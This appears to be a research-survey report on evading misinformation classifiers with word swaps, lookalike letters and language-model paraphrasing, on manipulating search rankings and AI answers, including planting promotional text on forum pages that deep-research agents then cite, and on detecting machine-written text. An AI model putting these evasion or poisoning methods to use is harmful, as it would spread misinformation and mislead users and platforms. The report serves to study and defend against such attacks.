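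These figures count any change of label, including cases where the classifier newly flags a credible text. People who spread misinformation want the opposite change, where a text the classifier had flagged now passes. The next table gives the best attack's score when only those changes count.

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Gemma, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
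| Hyperpartisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Fact-checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Rumour detection looks much less safe here. For three of the four classifiers, the best attack scored about twice as high as when any change of label counted as a success.

The newer Gemma classifiers were usually more vulnerable than BERT, which dates from 2018. The best attack scored higher against Gemma in six of the eight comparisons, and by 27 per cent for the larger Gemma on fact-checking, although Gemma was the more accurate fact-checker on unaltered text. But the BiLSTM, the oldest design, was the easiest to attack in every task, and the larger Gemma was the hardest to attack on hyperpartisan news. When any change of label counted as a success, Gemma did worse than BERT in only four of the eight comparisons.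 To save computing power, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma with a method that adjusts only a small part of the model at reduced precision, which may have contributed to its vulnerability. The results are good evidence that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness, but weaker evidence that newer language models are inherently fragile.

### Whether the meaning survived

The researchers read 80 of the altered texts, the 20 highest-scoring from each task, and judged that 82.5 per cent still conveyed the original message. That is a best case, since most altered texts scored lower. Eight of the 20 rumour threads and five of the 20 fact-checking texts had changed too much, which accounted for nearly all the failures.

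In one fact-checking example, the attack changed the year in a claim about a 1986 film to 1987. The Wikipedia passage still gave 1986, so the change made the claim false and the classifier was right to change its verdict. BODEGA counted this as a successful attack and gave it a high score. Some of the apparent weakness of fact-checking classifiers therefore comes from scoring errors.

A 2024 competition, InCrediblAE, showed how large this error can be. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how six teams attacked classifiers on the four BODEGA tasks and on tweets about COVID-19. The targets were a BiLSTM, BERT and a version of RoBERTa trained partly on altered texts. The winner's average BODEGA score was 0.75, compared with 0.43 for the best earlier attack.

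Annotators then checked 100 of each team's successful attacks on RoBERTa in the fact-checking task. Multiplying the share of labels changed by the share that kept their meaning gives a rough estimate of how often each attack really worked:

| Kind of change | BODEGA score | Labels changed | Meaning kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing or removing words | 0.82 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| Replacing words (overall winner) | 0.80 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
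| Lookalike letters and split words | 0.71 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Replacing words | 0.66 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| Lookalike letters and replaced words | 0.51 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| Lookalike letters | 0.44 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

The two attacks with the highest automatic scores did worst with human readers. Fact-checking is an unusually strict test because changing a year or name changes the claim, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to partisan articles. Agreement between the annotators was also only moderate. Even so, an automatic score of 0.8 is a poor guide to how many usable texts an attack produces.

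Lookalike letters did well because readers hardly notice them, but they are among the easier changes to undo with software that corrects spelling or spots abnormal text. Such software has nothing to correct in a fluent rewording that uses ordinary words and letters.

### Paraphrasing with a language model

Early automatic paraphrasing worked poorly. In the original BODEGA tests, a paraphraser from 2018 changed the labels on 82 per cent of news articles, but its output hardly resembled the originals and its score rounded to zero. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) tried again with a small open language model and limited the attacker to 50 queries per text, because social media sites are estimated to allow between 10 and 100 posts a day.

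The table shows the share of labels that changed when BERT was the classifier. Both word-replacement columns use the same attack as the first results table. The unlimited figures come from the InCrediblAE overview.

| Task | Word replacement, unlimited queries | Word replacement, 50 queries | Paraphrasing, 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 96% | 0% | 30% |
| Fact-checking | 77% | 31% | 64% |
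| Propaganda | 70% | 35% | 56% |
| Rumours | 44% | 5% | 17% |

The 50-query limit stopped the older attack completely on news articles, because the attack used all its queries to work out which words mattered. A version adapted to the limit reached 11 per cent. Paraphrasing did better because each attempt changes more of the text, and the language model proposes changes that already fit the sentence.

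Larger changes to a text are more likely to alter its meaning. When the attack used whole paraphrases, similarity of meaning averaged only 0.54 for the single sentences in the propaganda task, compared with 0.90 for news articles, where most of the text stayed the same. A more careful version, which used only parts of each paraphrase, raised the similarity for single sentences to 0.71 but changed fewer of their labels (39 per cent). One of the two versions had the highest BODEGA score, or tied for it, in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and classifier.

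Two linguists compared the paraphrasing attack's output with that of the best older attack, without knowing which was which. When they had a preference, they judged the paraphrasing attack's text closer to the original meaning in 64 to 75 per cent of cases, depending on the task. Their preferences on naturalness were nearly even for propaganda and rumours, but they favoured the paraphrasing attack in 59 per cent of cases for partisan news and only 40 per cent for fact-checking, where the language model tended to repeat itself. These judgements are relative, so they don't show how many of the texts would convince a reader. The language model also replaced crude or inflammatory wording with euphemisms, which are poorly suited to misinformation.

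### Defences and their costs

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which engineers generate altered texts and train the classifier to label them correctly. InCrediblAE's RoBERTa was trained this way, using the same word-replacement attack as in the tables above. On hyperpartisan news, that attack changed 67 per cent of RoBERTa's labels and 96 per cent of BERT's. On propaganda, it changed 32 per cent of RoBERTa's and 70 per cent of BERT's. The results for the two classifiers were almost the same on fact-checking and rumours. RoBERTa and BERT are different models, so the training may not explain the whole gap. One of the leading teams still changed between 87 and 100 per cent of RoBERTa's labels in each of the five tasks, though it needed over 15,000 queries for an average rumour thread.

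*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of defences. The table shows the share of altered tweets that fooled the classifier, so lower is better. Journalists had labelled the tweets as rumours or not. The rewording attack is the language-model method from 2024.

| Defence | Characters | Words | Rewording | Mixed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
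| None (BERT) | 57% | 58% | 44% | 75% |
| Adversarial training | 51% | 49% | 40% | 63% |
| Cleaning up the text with a language model | 19% | 21% | 20% | 35% |
| Averaging over rewordings | 16% | 16% | 23% | 32% |
| Averaging over rewordings and five classifiers | 12% | 15% | 15% | 20% |

Adversarial training helped least of these defenses, probably because it prepares a classifier mainly for the attacks used in training. In averaging, a language model writes several new versions of each incoming post, the classifier scores them and the original, and the average score decides the label. An attacker has searched for one particular wording that fools the classifier, and rewording it will often remove whatever made it work.

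Chai and colleagues also give a lower limit for how often the average is right:

probability of a correct label ≥ 1 − σ² / ((N + 1) × δ²)

N is the number of rewordings, σ² is the variance of the classifier's scores for texts with that meaning, and δ is the distance between the average score and the threshold for flagging. If σ and δ are both 0.2 (invented values), four rewordings guarantee at least 80 per cent and nine guarantee at least 90. The guarantee assumes that the classifier is right on average about texts with this meaning, and that its errors on different versions are unrelated. Both assumptions could fail for a false story written like a sober news report. Its rewordings would probably sound sober too, so a classifier that relies on style would be wrong about all of them.

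The full system adds adversarial training and learned weights for the five classifiers. An attack not used in training fooled it 13 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the best rival, which had also been given rewordings and five classifiers. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from combining many judgements.

It is harder to tell how much these defences reduce accuracy on unaltered texts. Chai and colleagues warn that training a classifier too strongly to treat similar texts alike can make it worse on unaltered ones. Their measure of accuracy under attack doesn't capture this loss, because it covers only altered texts and originals that the classifier already got wrong. It leaves out the unaltered posts that the classifier labels correctly, which are most of what a platform handles. If a defence raised the false positive rate by just one percentage point, a platform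 with a million harmless posts a day would wrongly flag 10,000 more of them. Averaging also requires a language model to rewrite every post, which takes far more computation than running BERT once.

Another approach keeps training the classifier as the attacks change and gives it evidence to check. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, had a language model turn real news articles into false ones over five rounds, using feedback on what had made its earlier attempts detectable. After each round they trained the detector on the new fakes, and they gave it related articles from a collection of about 811,000. The detector outperformed both other trained detectors and general language models that could also look up evidence. It also did better on fakes from a generator it hadn't trained against. But these attacks change the facts, for example by inventing a cause for an explosion that police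 hadn't explained, so the results don't show how well the detector would recognise a false claim that had only been reworded.

### How far the results apply to real platforms

The attackers in these experiments have an easier job than real ones. Platforms reveal almost nothing about their moderation systems, and a user whose post is removed doesn't see a score that would show whether the last change helped. Przybyła and colleagues designed their method to need such a score, so that services could test their own classifiers with it but attackers couldn't use it directly. Query limits also work, as the fall from 96 per cent to zero on news articles shows.

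Better paraphrasing weakens the protection that query limits give. The language model in the 50-query experiment had 7 billion parameters and dated from 2024, and much stronger models are now widely available. If a larger share of paraphrases fools the classifier on the first attempt, the attacker needs fewer queries and has less use for a numerical score. Singh and colleagues estimate that rewriting an article costs only a few cents. An attacker may not need to query the platform's own classifier. Chai and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which texts altered to fool one classifier also fooled two others, 85 and 90 per cent of the time.

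The objection that altered texts read badly is weakening for the same reason. It holds for swapped words and broken grammar, which a human moderator would often notice. But the linguists already preferred the language model's versions on meaning, and its repetitiveness is the sort of fault that stronger models largely no longer have. The euphemisms may last longer, because they seem to come from safety training rather than a lack of ability.

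Signals from outside the text offer more durable protection, because rewording a post doesn't change the account behind it. The BODEGA paper also suggests using classifiers to prioritize posts for human review rather than to make the final decision.

A more basic objection is that rewording a text can change its correct label, however good the paraphrase. A sentence counts as propaganda partly because of its loaded language. If a paraphrase removes that language, a classifier that stops flagging the sentence may be right, even though the underlying claim is the same. For propaganda and partisan news, an attack counted as successful may therefore have worked only because it toned the message down. A false factual claim, by contrast, stays false even in calmer language.

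## Manipulating search rankings and AI answers

Someone who rewords a flagged post only has to get it past a classifier, but a publisher who wants visitors from a search engine has to outrank other pages, and most pages never do. Trying anyway can make sense if each page costs little to produce, and language models have cut that cost to almost nothing.

### What a page has to earn

A rough formula for the money a publisher can expect from one page is

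expected return = p × n × v − c

where p is the chance that the page ranks well, n is the number of visits it gets if it does, v is the value of a visit and c is the cost of writing the page. Suppose that a page that ranks well gets 2,000 visits over its lifetime, that each visit earns one cent from adverts, and that one page in 200 ranks well (all assumed numbers). A successful page then brings in $20, and the average page brings in 10 cents.

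| Cost of writing a page | Expected return per page | Return on 100,000 pages | Chance of ranking needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | −$19.90 | −$1,990,000 | Certainty |
| 50 cents | −40 cents | −$40,000 | 1 in 40 |
| 1 cent | +9 cents | +$9,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

The middle row uses the 50 cents an article that content farms paid students around 2008. At that price, this publisher loses money unless at least one page in 40 ranks. At one cent an article, it makes a profit even if only one page in 200 ranks.

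The last column also shows how strict a search engine's filters must be. The search engine can make 50-cent pages unprofitable by keeping their chance of ranking below 1 in 40. For one-cent pages, it has to keep the chance below 1 in 2,000, so its filters must be 50 times stricter.

The formula leaves out penalties, which can apply to a whole site. An established company could lose the visitors to its good pages too, while someone with a throwaway site has little to lose. The formula also treats p as fixed. If thousands of publishers make the same calculation, their pages compete for the same few places and p falls, perhaps until even one-cent pages only break even. At that point, a 50-cent page loses money unless it is much more likely to rank.

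Axios' *The digital world disruption* (2026) cites data from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that Google Search traffic to publishers fell by 34 per cent in a year. Over two years, small publishers lost 60 per cent of their search referrals and large ones lost 22 per cent. In the example, a 34 per cent drop in visits cuts a page's expected income from 10 cents to 6.6 cents, so a page that costs one cent to produce still makes a profit.

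In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, the search consultant Lily Ray cites a 2025 Pew study in which people clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on only 1 per cent of visits. A site funded by adverts earns nothing from a reader who doesn't click, but a company that sells a product can still benefit if the summary recommends it, so it has a reason to try to influence the summary.

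### How a page gets into an AI answer

An answer engine typically works in three steps, as Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, describe. A search system retrieves candidate pages, a reranker selects a few of them, and a language model writes an answer that cites some of those. A publisher has some influence at each step:

- Retrieval: the publisher can let the engine crawl the page and cover the subject in the words that people search for. It can also choose where to publish, since a post on a large forum benefits from the forum's standing.
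- Selection: the publisher can answer the question directly and support the answer with evidence, or with something that looks like evidence. It has no control over how good the competing pages are.
- Writing: the publisher can make a claim easy to find and repeat. The model may still prefer other sources, or what it learned in training.

The chance that an answer names a product is roughly the product of three probabilities:

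P(named) = P(retrieved) × P(selected, if retrieved) × P(named, if selected)

If each of the three steps has, for illustration, a 50 per cent chance of success, the product appears in 12.5 per cent of answers. A more persuasive claim does not help a page that the engine never retrieves.

Kriplani (2026), in *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection*, added one passing mention of an invented brand to each of 1,000 articles, then asked a test system questions that did not name the brand. The study measured separately how often the system retrieved the altered passage and how often its answers mentioned the brand. In the most successful setting, the passage was among the first ten retrieved for 82.2 per cent of questions. The brand appeared in at most 62.7 per cent of answers. These figures are probably far higher than a publisher could expect on the web, because the highest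 retrieval rate came from questions generated from the articles themselves and each article competed with only 999 others.

An engine can also cite a page without repeating its main claim. From April to June 2026, Ray tracked AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, for 100 questions about the best business software. Many companies publish lists that rank their own product first. AI Overviews cited such lists in 323 cases, and in 224 of them (69 per cent) didn't recommend the company that published the list. In Ray's examples, they recommended better-known competitors from the same list. Ray believes Google changed how it treats these lists, but gives no earlier figure for comparison. The lists could still have helped a little, because Google might rarely have recommended these mostly lesser-known companies without them.

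### GEO and its benchmarks

Aggarwal and colleagues coined the term "generative engine optimization" (GEO) in a paper presented in 2024. *Scoring Without the Engine* (Bajemon and Rochet, 2026) reports that Aggarwal's team made nine kinds of edit to web pages and compared the answers to 10,000 queries with and without the edits. They counted the words in an answer that came from the edited page, giving more weight to words near the beginning of the answer. The three most effective edits added quotations, statistics and references to sources.

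Those results date from 2023 and no longer seem to hold. Bajemon and Rochet tried the same three edits on ten current engine families, four of them commercial. Because the edits add text, they compared each edited page with one padded to the same length with neutral filler. None of the edits changed how often any of the ten engines cited a page. Newer models may be less influenced by these edits, or part of the original effect may have come from length.

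Bajemon and Rochet, who work for a company and were testing their own method of scoring pages, acknowledge its weakness. Its scores had a correlation of only about 0.11 with how prominently engines cited the pages competing for a query. Models that also took the query into account reached about 0.4, so a page's fit with the question seems to matter much more than general polish.

Competition limits the gains further. Bajemon and Rochet cite a 2025 benchmark, C-SEO Bench, in which many tactics were ineffective or zero-sum. An answer has room for only a few sources, so when every competitor makes the same edit, the effects mostly cancel out.

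More recent methods use language models to learn which pages an engine tends to favour and rewrite other pages to match. Li and colleagues tested seven rewriting methods, including Aggarwal and colleagues' original one, with five models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On average, 50.3 per cent of answers used the rewritten page as a source. This is weak evidence that rewriting helped, because the figure doesn't subtract how often the models would have used the original page. Each question had ten candidate pages and the reranker passed on five, so a random choice would let a given page through half the time.

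*Humanity's Last Choice* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare. One benchmark may let a method add only a short text while another lets it rewrite the whole page, so a higher score may simply reflect more freedom to edit. The benchmarks also measure different outcomes. C-SEO Bench measures citation order and E-GEO measures product rankings, while SafeGEO also checks how good the recommendations remain. Together, these studies give little reason to expect large, reliable gains from polishing a page for current engines.

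### Planted claims

AI answers can be much easier to manipulate on a subject that no other pages cover. Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, had heard that companies were influencing chatbots with simple web pages. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that he tested this by posting a made-up ranking of technology journalists' skill at eating hot dogs on his personal website, which gets little traffic. The page took about 20 minutes to write, according to eWeek's *Google's AI Search Crackdown Puts Australian Businesses and Regulators on Notice*, and within 24 hours ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews were repeating the ranking as fact.

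Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data showed no search interest in the subject, so the page had practically no competition. The case shows that these engines would accept a single unsupported source, but not how they would treat a false claim about a subject that many reliable sites cover.

#### A commercial network in China

Some companies pay agencies to plant claims for them. In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped one such commercial network on three Chinese content platforms. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from an agency and noted which accounts published them. They then searched for other accounts that promoted the same clients and showed signs of coordination. They analysed 1,985 accounts found this way and classed 466,357 articles as paid promotion, regardless of whether people or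 machines wrote them. Software assigned most of those labels, and a human checker agreed with 89 per cent of a sample of 153.

These accounts have few followers, with a median of nine on Bilibili, the main platform in the study. Their articles therefore rely on search engines and AI assistants to reach readers, and they increasingly take a form that suits this. Articles that rank or recommend products in a category rose from 16 per cent of the core Bilibili accounts' promotions in 2024 to 57 per cent in 2025.

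Tang and colleagues then put buyers' questions to nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. Accounts in the network had written 4.5 per cent of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. Counting copies on other sites raises the share to 7.2 per cent, and counting every page that named the client in question, including genuine coverage, raises it to 20 per cent. The researchers modelled their questions on the titles of the network's articles, so the shares for ordinary questions are probably lower.

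In a second test, eight assistants named the network's client in 52 per cent of 334 answers and the category's leading brand in 68 per cent. The clients' rate is high for brands that are not nationally known, but nobody knows how often the assistants would have named them without the campaign, and some also had genuine coverage. The network's influence is clearest in the case of a bicycle maker, which it had named in 1,185 articles. Many of these placed the brand at the top of a supposedly traditional hierarchy of makers, and Baidu's assistant repeated the hierarchy in two of three runs.

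#### Comments on pages that agents already read

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied text planted on pages that other people had started. Deep-research agents are AI systems that run many searches and write a long report with sources. For different questions on the same topic, these agents often retrieve the same few forum threads and other pages that the public can contribute to.

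The researchers ran questions on 11 topics through three open-source agents. They intercepted the agents' search results and added a short text promoting an invented product or business to one of the returned pages, without posting anything on the live web. The table gives percentages of all runs, except in the last column.

| Agent | Retrieved the planted text | Cited the page | Named the invented entity | Named it, if retrieved |
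|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, 38 to 51 per cent of reports cited the planted text. The detailed results show that this is the share of reports that named the invented entity when the agent had retrieved the text. Across all runs, the share was 22 to 37 per cent.

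Even these figures may be too high for a real attack. In this test the planted text always appeared in the short extract shown with a search result, but a real search engine might pick a different part of the page. When the agents read whole discussion threads, with planted text on three pages, they named the entity in 18 to 31 per cent of runs. The agents also used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. On the other hand, the simulation placed the text at the end of each page, where an agent is least likely to use it.

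The risk also varied by topic. When the agents had retrieved the text, they named an invented roadside-assistance service in 45 to 100 per cent of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30 per cent. The researchers suspect that language models treat unknown cryptocurrencies more cautiously.

Commercial agents differ in how often they cite such pages, which made up 3 of 748 citations by OpenAI's Deep Research and 12.1 per cent of those by Google's Gemini Deep Research. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test the attack on either without publishing false claims on the live web.

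After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements said people were already trying such attacks there. The researchers then simulated one using 460 questions about supplements, and the agent's reports named a non-existent compound in 10 per cent of cases.

### The Pravda dispute

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims. Chatbots have sometimes repeated these claims or cited the sites, and researchers disagree about why. One explanation, sometimes called "LLM grooming", is that the network publishes so many pages that language models absorb its claims in training or keep finding them in searches. Alyukov and colleagues reject this explanation in a 2025 article that Tang and colleagues cite. They attribute the references to "data voids", where a chatbot finds the network's pages because hardly anyone else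 has written about the subject.

An invented example shows how the two explanations interact. Suppose the network publishes 50 pages about each of two claims, and an engine picks its sources at random from all the relevant pages. If only five other pages cover the first claim, the network supplies 91 per cent of the candidates. If 950 other pages cover the second, it supplies 5 per cent. Publishing 500 pages about the second claim would raise that to 34 per cent. Volume therefore matters in both cases, but the network needs far fewer pages when little else has been published about a claim. If the engine treated all the network's copies as one source, its share would fall to 17 per cent for the first claim and 0.1 per cent for the second.

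Researchers could tell the explanations apart by asking a model about claims that were publicised equally but have different amounts of other coverage. Repeating the questions with web search switched off would show whether a claim had entered the model in training.

The commercial cases offer some indirect evidence that fits the data-void explanation somewhat better, although findings about products may not apply to wartime propaganda. Germain needed only one page on a subject no one else had covered, so mass publication isn't necessary. Tang and colleagues found no relationship between the number of articles the network published about a client and how often assistants named it. A separate test of 40 clients with widely differing numbers of articles gave the same result. When the researchers asked whether one client, a stock-advice company, was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned that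 regulators had penalised it, even though the network had published articles defending it.

A data void doesn't rule out manipulation, since a propagandist can look for neglected subjects and fill them. But the two explanations suggest different remedies. Engines need to recognise networks and discount copies if the problem is volume. If it is gaps in coverage, reliable publishers could fill them, and chatbots that find only one kind of source could tell users so.

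### Google's rules and their enforcement

On 15 May 2026 Google made clear that its spam policies cover AI answers. Its definition of spam had mentioned only deceiving users and manipulating search systems into ranking content highly. Google added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", Barry Schwartz reports in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. PPC Land (2026) notes that the change applied existing rules, including the policy on scaled content abuse, to AI Overviews and to AI Mode, Google's more conversational search, and introduced no new ones. Google can rank an offending site lower or remove it from results.

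In June Google released its second spam update of the year, the first since the clarification. In *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, Southern (2026) connects the update with the Cornell Tech experiment on deep-research agents. If someone plants a comment in a popular forum thread, demoting the forum would also hide the honest comments around it.

Google seems to have acted against self-ranking lists before it changed the wording. Some software companies that relied heavily on such lists lost 30 to 50 per cent of their search visibility in January 2026, according to Search Engine Land's *Google may be cracking down on self-promotional ‘best of’ listicles*, which draws on Ray's research. Many of the affected sites had also published large amounts of AI-generated text, so the lists may not have been the cause.

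Google's AI Overviews also appear to be citing self-ranking lists less often. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports this fall and Ray's finding that 83 per cent of the AI answers that cited a self-ranking list left out the company that published it. Google's filters could explain the fall, but so could companies deleting their lists, as Shopify appears to have done with many of its own. Rijo also points out that consultancies like Ray's sell help to companies that Google has penalised.

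Manipulators also adapt. In March 2026 a Chinese television programme showed how an agency had made assistants recommend a fictitious product. On the network's core Bilibili accounts, titles that promise a ranking fell from 50 per cent of promotional articles in December 2025 to 18 per cent in September 2026, while titles phrased as a buyer's question became more common. The bicycle maker's campaign kept using rankings until September, then changed within days. Many of the new articles warned readers about misleading rankings before giving the brand's "real" position. A filter for ranked lists would have missed most of them.

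### Defences and their side effects

Perplexity filters, which remove surprising text, are a common defence against planted text because some older attacks produced gibberish, but they fail against fluent text. Zhang and colleagues found that extracts containing planted text had lower perplexity than ordinary ones, so a filter would discard human posts first. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a perplexity filter reduced the use of rewritten pages only from 50.3 to 50.0 per cent.

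Another option is to block all sites where the public can post. This stops attacks through those sites, and for Co-STORM it lowered an automatic score of report quality only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues warn that the score is a poor measure of what readers lose. Someone who wants to know how other customers managed to cancel a contract may need the posts that the block removes.

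Li and colleagues' own defence, GEO Defender, works at the selection and writing steps. They trained a reranker on 36 examples to place a page's original version, and another useful page, above its rewrite. The training works on a correction for each page:

correction = log (ranking probability after training / ranking probability before)

A negative correction demotes a page. Training makes the correction lower for rewrites than for honest pages, and keeps the corrections for two honest pages similar so that their order doesn't change much. For rewrites that still get through, the language model receives written advice on using sources. Another model compiled this advice by comparing successful and failed defences.

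The table shows the results for GPT-5.5. The last column shows how much its answers used honest sources, where 100 is the level in an answer to the same question with no rewritten page.

| Defence | Answers using the rewritten page | Use of honest sources |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 89.7 |
| Fixed warning to the model | 36.4% | 71.7 |
| Trained reranker only | 10.1% | 98.8 |
| Written advice only | 10.4% | 78.0 |
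| GEO Defender (both) | 5.0% | 86.7 |

The fixed warning mostly made the model use fewer sources of any kind. The written advice had the same side effect to a lesser degree. An operator might reasonably prefer the reranker alone, which protects less but keeps more honest sources.

Across all five models, GEO Defender reduced the use of rewritten pages from 50.3 to 6.2 per cent, while average answer quality hardly changed. The reduction may be too large. The rewritten pages keep the facts of the originals, so a fair defence would remove the advantage of rewriting and leave each page about as prominent as before. Five of the ten candidate pages reach the model, so an ordinary page should appear in well over 6 per cent of answers. GEO Defender therefore seems to make optimised pages less prominent than they were before rewriting.

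Bajemon and Rochet limit the reward for optimisation instead. Their page score passes each measured feature through a square root:

adjusted feature = 100 × √(feature / 100)

Raising a feature from 0 to 25 adds 50 points to its adjusted value, but adding another 50 requires raising the feature from 25 to 100. In tests, exaggerating the features that the score rewards gained an attacker at most 6 points out of 100. Honest pages need no label under this method, but attacks of a kind it wasn't designed for still evaded it.

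### Where optimisation becomes manipulation

Li and colleagues hold that optimisation and manipulation differ in intent, not mechanism. Google also refers to purpose in its policies, for instance when it forbids mass-producing pages mainly to manipulate rankings. Intent is a sensible moral test, but an automated scorer can't detect it, and the features that generative engine optimisation (GEO) amplifies, such as statistics, citations and confident phrasing, are also common in good pages.

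Truth is easier to check, at least in principle. The hot-dog ranking fails a test of truth, but an accurate article that an agency publishes through dozens of accounts would pass. Under Chinese law, readers must be able to recognise advertising. Tang and colleagues explain that an unlabelled article promoting a client is therefore covert advertising, even if every statement in it is correct. Disclosure seems the better test for paid articles, because readers and engines both treat agreement among separate accounts as independent evidence.

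AI answers make disclosure harder. Visitors to a company's website can see that the company is calling its own product the best. If an assistant repeats the recommendation in its own words, the reader may not learn where it came from, even though the company hid nothing. Engines could address this by saying who made the claim or by ignoring companies' opinions of their own products.

By any of these standards, the owner of the household site does nothing wrong by adding a sourced figure to the kettle page and moving the answer to the top. Both changes help the reader. A defence trained to demote optimised pages could still push the page down, because manipulators make the same edits.

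## How well machine-written text can be detected

A search engine could try to filter out all machine-written text instead of looking for signs of optimisation. The kettle page would then pass the filter even after its owner moved the answer to the top, provided that a person wrote the page and the filter classified it correctly.

### False flags and base rates

Even a small error rate causes trouble when people write most sites. Suppose a filter checks 10,000 sites, of which 5 per cent, or 500, are machine-written. If it catches all 500 but also flags 1 per cent of the 9,500 human-written sites, it makes 95 mistakes. It has flagged 595 sites in total, and 16 per cent of those flags, about one in six, are wrong. In general,

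wrong share of flags = f × (1 − m) / [f × (1 − m) + (1 − k) × m]

where m is the machine-written share of all sites, f is the false positive rate and k is the false negative rate. The table applies the formula to error rates that He and Govindan report for Binoculars, the open-source detector inside DeGenTWeb, and for DeGenTWeb itself. The Binoculars rates come from tests on single texts.

| Detector | False positive rate | False negative rate | Wrong flags if 5% is machine-written | Wrong flags if 20% is machine-written |
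|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1% | 0% | 16% | 4% |
| Binoculars, lenient setting | 5% | 20% | 54% | 20% |
| Binoculars, strict setting | 1% | 27% | 21% | 5% |
| DeGenTWeb, whole sites | 0.12% | 1.5% | 2% | 0.5% |

The false positive rate matters most here. The strict setting misses more machine-written text, but it cuts the share of flags that are wrong from over half to about a fifth. Flags on personal sites would be wrong more often than average, since few of those sites are machine-written.

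### Likelihood tests

Detectors like Binoculars look for predictable text, but perplexity alone is a poor test because it also depends on the subject. A machine-written sea shanty about kettles will contain odd combinations of words, since the request was odd. Binoculars corrects for this with two closely related models:

1. The first model measures how surprising each word of the text is, given the words before it. The average is the logarithm of the text's perplexity.
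2. At each point, the second model predicts the next word, and the first model measures how surprising those predictions are. The average shows how much surprise to expect from a language model in that context.
3. Binoculars divides the first average by the second. A low score suggests machine writing.

The numbers in this table are invented:

| Text | Surprise of its words | Expected surprise | Score |
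|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written page on kettles | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.00 |
| Machine-written page on kettles | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.80 |
| Machine-written sea shanty about kettles | 2.9 | 3.5 | 0.83 |

The shanty would look more human than the human-written page if judged by perplexity alone. Binoculars classifies all three texts correctly with a threshold of about 0.90, close to the one commonly used.

The method needs no examples of machine-written text, and it works better than most open alternatives. DeGenTWeb, by He and Govindan, tested 15 detectors. Binoculars and a similar test called Fast-DetectGPT each missed about 1.5 per cent of machine-written sites. OpenAI's old detector for GPT-2 text, the kind that Google researchers used in 2020 to score page quality, missed 68 per cent.

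With a fixed threshold, Binoculars detected only 87 per cent of individual pages on machine-written sites. If its mistakes were independent, a majority vote over 15 pages would miss only about one site in 4,500. DeGenTWeb, which combines the page scores in a more elaborate way, missed about one in 67. The mistakes evidently cluster on particular sites, perhaps because pages from one source share a style. Pooling pages therefore helps a lot when mistakes are scattered, but it can't help when the detector nearly always classifies a particular language model's text as human.

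### Trained classifiers

Gromadzki, Wróblewska and Kaliska (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text*, trained a classifier to detect machine-written text using an unusually large dataset. They collected ten sets of human writing, including blogs, news articles, tweets and essays. For each text they sampled, they had a language model rewrite it or write a new one from details such as its title. Twenty-one models produced 1.9 billion tokens this way. Because the human and machine-written texts covered the same subjects, the classifier couldn't tell them apart by topic.

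The classifier gives each token a probability of being machine-written, so in principle it can mark the machine-written part of a mixed document. It represents each token as a vector and joins this to the vector of the last token, which summarises the whole text. A final layer turns the combined vector into the probability. Training changes only that layer, not the underlying language model.

The best version labelled up to 99.6 per cent of tokens correctly in a test covering the 21 models. Twenty were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and the other was a small OpenAI model from 2025. This shows that a classifier can recognise generators it has been trained on, but Gromadzki and colleagues note that such classifiers tend to get worse on new generators, new subjects and paraphrased text.

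Pangram, the commercial detector used for several of the estimates of machine-written web text, also looks for characteristic features of machine writing. A company that sells a detector can keep retraining it as new language models appear, which may be the detector's main advantage over a free one that nobody updates.

### Text from 2026 models

DeGenTWeb's low error rates come from tests on sites written by older language models. In September 2026, He and Govindan repeated the test with newer models, generating 67 sites with the latest version of Wix's AI site builder and seven sites with each of nine language models released that year.

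| Generator | Machine-written sites that DeGenTWeb missed |
|---|---|
| Wix site builder, April 2025 | 2% |
| MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 to 29%, depending on the model |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86% |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 | 100% |
| Wix site builder, September 2026 | 100% |

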